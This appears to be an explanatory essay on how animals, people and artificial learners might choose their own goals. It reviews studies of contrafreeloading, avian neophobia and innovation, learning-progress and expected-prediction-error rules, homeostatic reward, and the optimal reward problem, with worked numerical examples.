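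The resemblance may be superficial, because searching for food also provides information. An animal that knows several sources of food is safer if one of them fails. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes behavior in Mongolian gerbils that fits this explanation. They preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both. If the gerbils had adopted effort as a goal, seeing the food shouldn't have changed their choice. The review *Food Grinding Behavior* notes that hunger also makes contrafreeloading less common, as we would expect if animals weigh a drive to forage against the need to eat.

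If gathering information is the reason, contrafreeloading should be rarer in animals that don't need to search for unpredictable food. This is close to the generalist argument, but the evidence doesn't show a clear link with diet. Giraffes mostly eat leaves, yet they contrafreeload in zoos. Cats showed the opposite preference in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021). Pet dogs were willing to work for food but didn't prefer to (*Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*). People have fed cats and dogs for a long time, so these results may have more to do with domestication than with how many foods their ancestors ate.

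### Comparing generalists with specialists

*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) compared fear of new things in 1,439 birds from 136 species. It measured how long each bird took to touch familiar food with and without a new object beside it, and used the difference as the bird's score for wariness.

Species with broader diets were less wary. For each extra food category a species eats, out of seven, the delay caused by the object was about 62 seconds shorter (95% credible interval 13 to 109 seconds). The number of habitats a species uses had no detectable effect on this delay. In a second analysis of the raw times, Miller and colleagues report that habitat specialists were warier, but the coefficient in their table has the opposite sign. The result for diet is therefore much more secure than any result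 for habitat.

But a bird that eats sooner beside a strange object still wants the same food and is just less afraid, so it has not adopted a new goal. At most, low wariness gives an animal more chances to find new things to do.

Studies of innovation come a little closer. Researchers count published reports of birds eating something new or using a new technique, and correct the counts for known biases. These counts are higher in birds with broader diets and habitats (summarized in Lefebvre, 2021). This link could be circular, because a species that tries new foods will tend to have a broad diet by definition. In *Ecological generalism and behavioural innovation in birds*, Ducatez, Clavel and Lefebvre (2015) therefore ask whether it reflects technical intelligence or just the addition of new foods. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's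 finches* describes a comparison of more than 700 bird species, which found that diet generalists also have more technical innovations.

An innovation is usually a new way to reach an existing goal. Great tits that learned to open milk bottles, for example, found a new way to get food. They would be better evidence for self-set goals if they had kept opening the bottles when they were empty, and if some had specialized in bottles with red caps.

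Evidence from primates is mixed. Squirrel monkeys, which are generalists, were less wary and keener to handle puzzles than the more specialized titi monkeys. But Henke-von der Malsburg and Fichtel did not find this pattern in mouse lemurs. They caught 36 grey mouse lemurs, a generalist species, and 18 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, a more specialized one, and placed them in an unfamiliar arena with a toy car or a plastic Snoopy. The two species did not differ significantly in active exploration or in their interest in the toys.

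The lemurs then tried to get food out of a wooden box that opened in three ways. Both species did equally well on the first two. The third required them to modify a solution they already knew, and the specialists succeeded on a larger share of their attempts. Seven of the ten participating specialists met the criterion for solving it, compared with six of the twelve generalists, a difference too small to mean much. The samples are small and cover only two species, but the result goes against the researchers' prediction.

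Comparative studies provide little evidence that generalist species set more goals of their own. They measure wariness, exploration and problem-solving, but none records whether animals adopt arbitrary targets or later drop them.

### What else could explain the differences

Even the link between generalism and innovation may have another cause. Generalist birds tend to have larger brains, and a large brain might help an animal both to innovate and to live on many foods. Long life might also explain the link, because a long-lived animal has more time to run into new problems and to benefit from solving them, according to the ecological research centre CREAF (2016). Sol, Sayol and colleagues (2016), in *The life-history basis of behavioural innovations*, doubt that evolution selects for innovativeness itself and suggest it is a by-product of traits that evolved for other functions. In Darwin's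 finches, one such trait may be persistence, which helps birds that have to dig or pry for their food.

Captivity is a particular problem for studies of play. Captive animals often have free food, no predators and little to do, so they may play or work for food in ways they wouldn't in the wild. There is some evidence that problem-solving tests in captivity do reflect behavior in the wild. McGill University's *A model for the evolution of intelligence* describes a study of 203 birds from 15 species, in which success in captivity matched the species' record of innovation in the wild. Because that finding is about problem-solving, it doesn't show whether wild bumblebees roll things for fun.

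Related species also share traits they inherited from a common ancestor. *Ancestrality and evolution of trait syndromes in finches (Fringillidae)* concludes that the ancestors of today's finches were probably generalists and that most specialists evolved later. If one incurious specialist gave rise to five incurious specialist species, counting them as five separate cases would exaggerate the evidence that specialists are less curious. Miller and colleagues corrected for this with a family tree of birds. A comparison of two species can't correct for it, because any of the many differences between them might explain why one is more curious.

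### What language and culture add

Humans can take on a new goal quickly. McDougle's volunteers accepted a different goal image on every trial because of a label on a screen, while Reinhold's rats needed weeks of preparation and a graded course of training to learn one game. The comparison is uneven, because a game is harder than recognizing a picture. Still, a sentence can specify a target the listener has never seen anyone reach, such as swimming to an island and back without touching the sandbank. It can also include the test for success and the conditions for giving up.

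Culture preserves goals after the people who invented them have died. Nobody could aim to run a marathon in under four hours without clocks, an agreed distance and other runners to compare times with. Animals have some culture too, since innovations can spread through a population when individuals learn from one another. Culture makes it harder to decide which human goals are self-set, because a runner can choose her own target time but get the idea of a marathon from others.

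Language also makes human goals easier to detect. A person can announce a goal, whereas a researcher has to infer a crow's goal from its behavior and could easily miss it. This may explain some of the apparent gap between humans and other animals. The human case can't settle the generalist argument either, because our species combines a broad diet with a large brain, a long life and language, and any of these might have made our goals so flexible.

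## How might a learner choose its own goals?

Someone with a free afternoon could work on a difficult piano piece, play one she already knows, or try to predict coin tosses. Suppose reaching any goal earns her a reward of 1. Maximizing reward would then favour whichever goal she can reach soonest, and most of all one she has already reached, such as sitting on the piano stool. A learner that sets its own goals therefore needs some way other than this reward to compare them.

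### Surprise and progress

A learner might choose its goals by seeking surprise. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a learner whose reward was proportional to the errors in its predictions (Schmidhuber, 2010). Such a reward is called intrinsic because it is computed from the learner's own state, with no outside reward. This learner seeks out whatever it can't yet predict, which sounds like a good way to learn.

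A learner that always chooses what surprises it most can get stuck on something random. Suppose it can listen to a short repeating tune or watch somebody toss a coin, and it predicts what comes next in each case. At first, half its predictions are wrong for both. Each round of practice would lower its error rate on the tune by 10 percentage points, until it reached zero, but its error rate on the coin would stay at 50%. After one round, the coin is the more surprising of the two, so the learner abandons the tune and watches the coin forever.

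Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded improvements in prediction instead. The tune now earns the learner 10 points a round, and the coin earns it nothing. Once the learner has mastered the tune, the tune earns nothing either, and the learner moves on. In an artificial environment with random elements, Schmidhuber found that this system could outperform earlier ones that explored by methods like random search. He later compared such learners to babies and scientists, who he thinks lose interest in what they can predict and in what stays unpredictable despite some effort.

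Researchers now call this quantity learning progress. It can apply to goals as well as predictions. For a goal, it is the change in the learner's success rate. A learner that used to reach a goal 3 times in 10 and now reaches it 6 times in 10 has made 30 percentage points of progress. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), which the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer co-wrote, describes learners that generate their own goals, select among them and decide what order to try them in.

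Researchers disagree somewhat about what a learner should do when its performance gets worse. Suppose the pianist once played a piece correctly 90% of the time but manages only 60% after a year without practice. Her progress is −30 points, so if she chooses pieces by progress she will avoid this one, although she could probably relearn it quickly. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign, which would make the forgotten piece attractive again. The drawback is that gains and losses due to luck no longer cancel out. If she were predicting coin tosses, both a winning streak and the losing streak after it would count as progress.

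### What people choose to practise

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people follow their own progress. In the study, 382 people played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the food they liked. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the preferred food depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

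Everyone had 15 practice turns with each family, then 250 turns to use as they liked, and received a flat payment of $1. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 were not told to learn anything.

The players expecting a test spent 36.9% of their turns on the random family, compared with 25% for an even split. The others spent 23.4% on it and preferred the easiest family, at 33.0%. So the instruction to learn led people to choose the random family more often, though partly out of obedience, since the test would cover that family too. The instruction also made people learn more. Among those expecting a test, 88 of 196 mastered all three learnable families, by getting at least 13 of 15 guesses right, though 52 of the 186 uninstructed players did too.

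To find out what was driving these choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

appeal = a × success rate + b × learning progress

and fitted the weights a and b separately for each player. Both quantities came from the player's last 15 guesses about that family. Progress was the absolute difference between the success rate in the first 10 of those guesses and in the last 9, which overlap slightly. Even after a penalty for having an extra weight, the model with both quantities fitted best for 71% of the players expecting a test and 74% of the others.

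Progress therefore helps predict people's choices, but this doesn't mean that people generally seek it. After rescaling, the weights ran from −1 to 1, and the average weight on progress was only 0.06 with the test and 0.08 without it. Individual weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many players must have avoided families where their success rate was changing. The measure is also noisy. A player guessing at random would show about 14 percentage points of "progress" on average through luck alone, and a player with a perfect record would show none.

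Following progress seems to help players learn. Ten and colleagues compared players who mainly sought progress with players who mainly sought families they were bad at. The progress-seekers had a weaker preference for the random family over the hardest learnable one, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of the others.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) used a different game and a measure of progress that kept its sign. Their 55 participants guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch between three characters at any time and received no reward for correct guesses. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a fairly stable centre. Another hid close to a centre that often moved, and the third was in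 between in both respects.

Participants tended to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in progress lowered the odds of leaving by about 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). When they did leave, an increase of one standard deviation in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27. Novelty had a much larger effect on that choice, multiplying the odds by 2.39, but it mattered less as the game went on. Participants didn't get better at predicting the widely scattered character, and they liked it least.

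These results matter more because earlier studies of adults had found no such effect. In one study that Poli and colleagues discuss, people played games chosen from a set of 64 that varied in difficulty, and their own reports of their progress were unrelated to what they chose next. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they hadn't tried. People may report their progress poorly even when it affects their behavior, so Poli and colleagues inferred progress from a model of how their participants learned.

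### Progress that doesn't show yet

Past performance can be a misleading guide to future learning. Someone trying every combination on a lock fails until she finds the right one, so her success rate shows no progress, even though each wrong combination she rules out brings her closer. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call such hidden progress "latent learning progress" and test whether people use it to choose goals.

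Their 175 participants played alchemists who chose which of six potions to make and then tried to find the recipe. If a recipe uses two of the four ingredients in a particular order, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possibilities. After nine different wrong attempts, only three remain, so the next attempt has a one in three chance of working even though the player has never succeeded. The researchers tracked the share of possibilities a player hadn't tried, here 3/12 or 0.25, and set it to zero once she found the recipe.

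This measure explained the participants' choices better than ordinary learning progress did, although people differed in their strategies. The result fits evidence described in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* that people become curious partly because they judge that further exploration is likely to teach them something. The alchemists' game suited latent progress unusually well, because each potion had one fixed recipe and feedback was always accurate. Participants could therefore rule out wrong recipes in a way that a pianist can't rule out wrong ways of playing a piece.

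As in Holton's task, people in all three experiments chose from options that the researchers had prepared, here between three and six of them. A rule based on progress can rank the goals a learner is considering, but it doesn't explain why she is considering those goals.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman proposed a different rule in *Subjective functions*, first posted in December 2025. The Gershman Lab's *Working papers* page lists it as submitted, so it may not have been peer reviewed. His agent has no fixed reward function. For any situation it might adopt as a goal, it gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that situation and 0 otherwise.

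The agent makes decisions at two levels. At the lower level it has a goal and chooses actions to reach it. At the higher level its possible "actions" are the goals themselves, so it needs a way to score them. Gershman uses the same score at both levels, the expected prediction error. This is the total reward prediction error that the agent can expect while pursuing a goal, with later errors discounted. In symbols, the error at step t is

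δ(t) = R(t) + γ V̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V̂ ("V-hat") is the agent's estimate of the value of its situation. An agent that pursues goals with a high expected prediction error is looking for pleasant surprises.

Take the corridor of rooms A, B and C again, with C as the goal and the same discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the agent underrates its prospects, with estimates of 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.80 for C. The errors on the way are:

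- at A: 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.15
- at B: 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22
- at C: 1 + 0 − 0.80 = 0.20

Discounting the later errors gives a total of 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.51.

There is a quicker way to get this number. The estimate for B raises the error at A by 0.9 × 0.50 and lowers the discounted error at B by the same amount, so it cancels out. The estimate for C cancels out too. What remains is the discounted reward, 0.81, minus the estimate the agent started with, 0.30. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it works for a path of any length:

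expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

The estimates have to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors. Otherwise the terms wouldn't cancel.

Suppose an agent is choosing among three goals. The first is two steps away, and the agent underestimates its value. The second is also two steps away, but the agent has mastered it and estimates its value exactly. The third is impossible to reach, but the agent estimates that it has some chance of reaching it.

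| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable and underrated | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Mastered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Unreachable but hoped for | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent picks the underrated goal. As it learns what that goal is worth, its estimate rises to 0.81 and the score falls to zero, so it has a reason to look for a new goal. Gershman describes such a goal as "played out". An agent that maximized value would instead keep choosing the same goal.

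While the agent pursues a goal, its starting estimate is constant, so maximizing the expected prediction error is the same as maximizing the true value. The agent therefore takes the most efficient route to whatever goal it has chosen. Children show this same conditional rationality when they play.

The rule also keeps the agent from getting stuck on random noise. Suppose the goal is to predict a coin toss, and the agent correctly values this at 0.5. Its error is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so the average is zero. A learner rewarded for the size of its errors would get 0.5 every time. Gershman notes that rules that ignore the sign of the error can also lead an agent to pursue goals that turn out worse than expected. In the table, such a rule would rank the unreachable goal above the mastered one.

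Gershman says the agent will find goals that are too easy or too hard uninteresting. This is roughly right, but the score depends on whether the agent underrates a goal, which is different from how hard it is. A very easy goal scores highly if the agent wrongly thinks it's difficult. Distance also limits the score. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal 20 steps away has a true value of only 0.12, so its score can't exceed that. An agent like this would not pursue a long-term goal, such as training for a marathon, unless it discounted the future much less.

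Once the agent has accurate estimates for everything it can reach, all those goals score zero and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture:

score = α × true value + (1 − α) × expected prediction error

With α at 0.2, the three goals in the table score 0.57, 0.16 and −0.08. The mixture breaks ties between mastered goals by favouring the closest ones, so a fully trained agent would go back to sitting on the piano stool.

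### How good is the evidence?

Gershman cites several findings about people and animals that his rule might explain. One is hedonic adaptation, the tendency for pleasures to fade as people get used to them. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people, and people enjoy a favourite food less as they keep eating it. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. These findings suggest that better-than-expected outcomes feel good and that the feeling wears off. They provide little evidence about how people choose goals, and some have other explanations. For example, people may enjoy a food less because they have eaten enough.

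People also prefer sequences that improve. They like rising payments better than falling ones, sometimes even when the rising payments add up to less. Gershman points out that, until the agent reaches its goal, the prediction error is roughly the rate at which its estimated value is rising. An agent that seeks positive prediction errors should therefore prefer sequences that improve.

But the telescoping sum makes this explanation less convincing. With a discount factor of 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23, while payments of 3, 2 and 1 are worth 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. If a person starts with the same estimate for both sequences, the falling one scores higher. If she knows exactly what each is worth, both score zero. The rule predicts a preference for rising payments only with a further assumption, such as that people underrate rising sequences more than falling ones.

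In another of Gershman's examples, pigeons chose between two options. One always delivered food after a white light. The other delivered food only half the time, with a green light when food was coming and a red light when it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the second option, even though it gave them half as much food. When the coloured lights no longer predicted anything, the pigeons strongly preferred the first option. They seem to have been attracted by the information itself, although it didn't help them get more food.

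Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of their options because of the delay between light and food. Good news would then be a positive surprise, and an agent that discounts its errors wants positive surprises early. In support, he notes that pigeons mostly choose the poorer option when the delay is long. Dopamine neurons also respond more to informative cues. In one study, the size of this difference predicted how much the animals preferred those cues, but the study didn't show that the neurons caused the preference.

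Underestimation alone doesn't explain the pigeons' choices, however. Suppose a pigeon values each option at 80% of its true worth. It underrates the certain option by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the uncertain one by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the rule favours the certain option. The rule would explain the pigeons' behaviour only if they underrated the informative option by more than the certain one. The delay doesn't obviously have this effect, since food follows a light after a delay in both cases.

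Information avoidance fits the rule better. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. If they are too optimistic, accurate information will on average be a bad surprise, and an agent that discounts its errors should put off bad surprises. But fear of bad news would also explain why they avoid testing, without any theory of how people choose goals.

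The most relevant evidence is that people choose tasks they are improving at, as in the experiments with monsters and hiding characters. Gershman cites similar results in four-year-olds. These experiments don't separate his rule from learning progress, because people who are improving at a task often do better than they expected. A better test would use two games that people learn equally fast, but where they expect to do better at one than the other. Learning progress would then predict no preference, while Gershman's rule would predict that people prefer the game where they had underestimated their ability.

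### Could an agent use this rule?

The rule requires the agent to compare its estimate with the true value, which the agent doesn't know. If it did, it would correct its estimate and there would be no difference. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect to be pleasantly surprised on average, because it would already have raised its expectations. To use the rule, the agent needs a second estimate that is better than the first in some way.

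Gershman deals with part of this problem. The score for a goal assumes that the agent will pursue it in the best possible way, but he acknowledges that the agent might not know how to do that when choosing. He suggests using a substitute, such as the best policy for its current goal. The agent can then calculate a score, but a policy designed for one goal may be a poor guide to the value of another, just as someone who knows the best way to cook dinner can't use that to judge how well she would play the piano.

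Another solution is to use past errors. Gershman says the closest existing method is the Positive Error Bias algorithm, which learns to predict the error that follows each action and favours actions with high predicted errors. An agent could do the same for goals. If the underrated goal in the table has just produced an error of 0.51 and the agent corrects its estimate by half of that, the next error will be about 0.26. So a recent error helps predict the next one, although it overstates its size. Using past errors makes the rule similar to learning progress, and it gives no guidance about goals the agent has never tried. Latent progress might help with those goals if the agent understands the task well enough to know how many possibilities remain.

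An agent might also score better by staying pessimistic. If its estimate for a goal it has mastered stayed at 0.30, it would get a pleasant surprise of 0.51 every time it reached the goal. In Gershman's equations, the agent chooses only its policy and its goal while its estimates stay roughly fixed, so it can't lower an estimate just to raise its score. But the equations still give higher scores to an agent that learns slowly from success, or forgets it. A designer would have to make sure the agent's estimates improve with experience, even though better estimates lower its scores.

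An agent that reconsiders its goal along the way may also abandon it too soon. In the corridor example, the goal scores 0.51 from room A. From room B, its true value is 0.90 and its estimated value is 0.50, so it scores only 0.40. If another goal scores 0.45 at that point, the agent will switch to it when it is one step from reaching the original goal. People tend to make the opposite mistake and stay with a goal too long. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that commitment has benefits, including keeping people motivated when they have no accessible reward signal. They propose separate algorithms for choosing a goal and pursuing it, whereas Gershman uses one score for both.

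Simulations could show how serious these problems are, but Gershman's paper contains none, and he says the proposal is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He leaves open how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals and which settings would make it work. He also suggests experiments to test whether the rule can predict the goals people choose, whether differences between people correspond to different values of α, and whether stimulating dopamine neurons changes which goals an animal selects.

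## Is there a fixed objective beneath the goals that people choose?

In 2009, Terry Burrows became the fastest window cleaner on record by cleaning three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds at a competition in Blackpool. Gershman cites him, along with the pub visitor Bruce Masters, as someone with an essentially arbitrary goal. But Burrows may have wanted the record to win admiration, and he may have wanted admiration because people who sought it left more descendants. If so, he chose his goal because it served an objective he had inherited.

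Gershman's own agent also keeps changing its goals, but it always chooses them by the same rule. If something fixed also underlies people's goals, it could be a long list of inborn training signals, a need to keep the body in balance, or a single quantity that every living thing minimizes.

### Inherited training signals

In 2016, Marblestone and colleagues hypothesized that the brain optimizes many cost functions. One of their reasons was that a genome may need less information to specify a cost function from which an animal can quickly learn a solution than to specify the solution itself. A duckling, for example, inherits a rule for learning a template of its parent, rather than the template itself. It learns the template from experience early in life, then uses it to generate targets for learning other skills, such as foraging.

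Human babies may learn about hands in a similar way. Marblestone and colleagues describe a computer model that starts with a crude detector for things that set other things in motion. These are often hands, so the detector supplies examples from which a second system learns what hands look like. Faces can also be found roughly, by looking for two dark dots above a line. Since faces tend to turn towards hands, the model can then learn where somebody is looking. This sequence works in the model, but babies may learn differently.

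In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone restated his hypothesis using the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, can do little at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. It produces inborn reflexes, along with the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

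People care about things that none of their ancestors encountered, which is difficult for this theory to explain. Somebody may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, but no inborn circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that the learning subsystem contains predictors that learn to anticipate what the steering subsystem is about to do. He calls them Thought Assessors.

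In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explains how this might work for spiders. Suppose something small and dark skitters towards a child, and an inborn circuit makes her flinch. A predictor then strengthens its connections from the neurons that would have helped it predict the flinch, including those that represent spiders. Years later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same neurons and alarm her, although she can't see anything. Learning has added a new trigger for her inborn reaction without changing how she reacts to small dark things.

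Songbirds provide better evidence that a fixed rule can lead to a learned goal. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to whether a note comes out closer to or further from the memorized song, although the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Two birds with different tutors aim at different songs, even though they may have inherited the same rule. Some human goals that seem invented could have a similar origin.

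The evidence for Byrnes's wider theory is less direct. Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the steering subsystem held many specific instructions. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types too. Marblestone considers the theory far from validated in its details, and in the interview he calls it very speculative.

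The theory is also very flexible. Byrnes allows for hundreds or even thousands of Thought Assessors, so almost any goal could be traced back to one of them after the fact. Even if he is right, people inherit many signals that change with age and depend partly on what they learn, rather than a single fixed objective.

### Reward as a return to balance

The rewards of eating, drinking and keeping warm may have a simpler basis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived them from set points, the levels at which the body tries to hold variables like temperature and blood sugar. The further the body is from its set points, the greater the animal's "drive". An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

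reward = drive before − drive after

Their formula for the drive combines several needs and has adjustable exponents. For a single need, the drive can be the square of the distance from the set point, which meets their conditions. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 units, and each meal adds 4.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 94 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
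| 94 | 98 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 98 | 102 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 102 | 106 | 4 | 36 | −32 |

The same meal has a high value for a hungry animal, no value for one that is nearly full, and a negative value for one that has already eaten too much. Every row uses the same formula, and only the state of the animal's body differs.

An animal that follows this formula should also prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average gain. At an energy level of 94, a sure gain of 2 units reduces the drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. An even chance of gaining 4 units or nothing has an average reward of only 16.

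Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it discounts the future. A version with separate time steps shows why. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, the discounted rewards add up to

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later drives, and the near future counts most. Without discounting, the rewards add up to its starting drive minus its final drive, whatever happens in between, so it could starve for a while without reducing its total reward. For example, an animal whose drive falls straight from 36 to 0 earns 36. If its drive first rises to 100 and then falls to 0, it earns −64 + 100, which is also 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns only −64 + 90 = 26.

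This kind of animal can also learn to prevent a problem. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model, this is rewarding because it reduces the overall deviation from normal temperature.

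But the body's actual needs can't fully explain what animals learn to do. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals estimate from taste and smell how much an outcome will help them. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. The objective that guides behaviour would then be a fallible estimate of the body's needs.

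The theory has trouble explaining why people and animals keep eating very tasty food after they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus for tastiness that doesn't depend on the drive. The bonus is plausible, but it means that balance is no longer the only source of reward. If we also added bonuses for admiration and for breaking records, the formula would cover Burrows too, but it would no longer explain much.

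### Wanting something that was always disgusting

A fixed rule of this kind can make an animal's wants change completely overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this in 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage with its own sound, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

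After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, which laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats rushed to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had only ever tasted disgusting to them. They pressed the lever over 1,000% more than on any earlier day.

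The rats' interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they continued to ignore the third one, so the drugs hadn't just made them excited about levers. Several days later, once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, again without any new taste of the strong solution.

If the rats had relied only on how good or bad the lever had been in the past, they should have kept avoiding it. They must have remembered that the lever meant salt and worked out the value of salt from the current state of their bodies. The homeostatic formula can produce this change in value. Suppose the set point for sodium is 100 and the solution adds 10. At a normal level, the solution takes the rat from 100 to 110, which gives a reward of −100, but after the injections it takes the rat from 90 to 100, which gives a reward of +100.

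Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, which adds a term for the current state of the brain to the value learned in the past. In normal conditions this term is zero. If the learned value of the salt lever is −2 and the state adds 3, the lever's value becomes +1. But the same addition would also make the third lever attractive by raising its value from 0 to 3. The extra term therefore has to apply specifically to salt, and the formula alone doesn't explain how.

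The experiment is small, and earlier training with the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find any lever attractive. The result may also apply more to cues than to plans. In some earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats that suddenly lacked sodium did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived, but in others they did press a lever that had been paired with salt.

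Researchers also don't know exactly where the brain calculates this new value. Dopamine neurons are an obvious candidate, and *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their response to the taste of salt depends on the body's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, had no effect on animals' appetite for salt. So a signal can change with the value of an outcome without being needed to make an animal want it.

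### Why animals don't pursue fitness itself

As Marblestone points out, a reward for each surviving descendant would come much too late for an animal to learn everything else from it. An animal also couldn't learn from a mistake that killed it. This makes fitness itself impractical as an inherited objective, even though it would seem to be the simplest one, given that natural selection favours fitness.

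Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise problem, known as the optimal reward problem. Suppose we have a learner with limited time and abilities, a range of environments it might live in, and a measure of its fitness over a whole lifetime. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the learner uses it:

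best reward = the r that maximizes E[fitness of a learner trained on r]

where E stands for the average over environments and lifetimes. This r can look very different from fitness. In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a small grid with boxes that it could open. Its fitness depended only on eating, and in one version food appeared in the boxes only during the second half of its life. The best reward functions also gave the agent something for opening boxes. An agent with such a reward learned to open them while they were still empty, and was ready when the food arrived. An observer who saw only the first half of its life might have said it was playing.

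Reward differs from fitness because learners are limited. An agent that already knew the consequences of everything it could do, and had unlimited time to plan, would do just as well if its reward were fitness itself. Real animals have short lives and little information, so they benefit from rewards for useful intermediate steps, likely including food, warmth, exploration and company.

Natural selection doesn't solve the optimal reward problem exactly, since it can only keep the better of the variants that arise. Its solutions also suit past environments. A reward for sweetness was useful when sweet things were mostly fruit, but it is less useful in a supermarket. The optimal reward problem can therefore explain why people inherit rewards for curiosity or status, and why they sometimes follow them at the expense of having children. Fitness helped determine which reward functions survived,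 but people learn from the rewards themselves, so this explanation doesn't imply that fitness is the objective they really pursue.

### One quantity for all living things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the boldest proposal for a single objective. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, organisms act to minimize surprise, which measures how improbable their situation is for a creature of their kind. The surprise of being in a state with probability p is −ln p. A body temperature that a species has 90% of the time has a surprise of about 0.1, and one that it has 0.1% of the time has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism can't easily calculate surprise, so it minimizes a related quantity, the free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

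Keramati and Gutkin suggest that drive, as they define it, is a special case of surprise. If a species is most often near its set points and rarely far from them, reducing drive can be equivalent to reducing surprise.

One objection to the free-energy principle is that an animal could avoid surprises by sitting in a dark, quiet room until it died. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, replied that a dark room would be very surprising to a creature that evolved to expect food and activity. This is a fair answer, but critics can object that the principle then rules out too little. It can explain both why a hermit stays at home (he expects quiet) and why Bruce Masters visits pub after pub (he expects to visit pubs). If we infer a person's expectations from his behaviour, the two will always match. The principle makes testable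 predictions only when somebody specifies the expectations independently, as Keramati and Gutkin do when they assume particular set points for the body.

### Goals that no inherited signal picks out

Even a complete list of inherited signals wouldn't specify which record Burrows should try to break. In another of Gershman's examples, 4,000 people formed a giant DNA helix on a beach in Bulgaria in 2016. A desire for admiration, company or novelty would fit that goal as well as it fits cleaning windows, and it would fit many other goals too.

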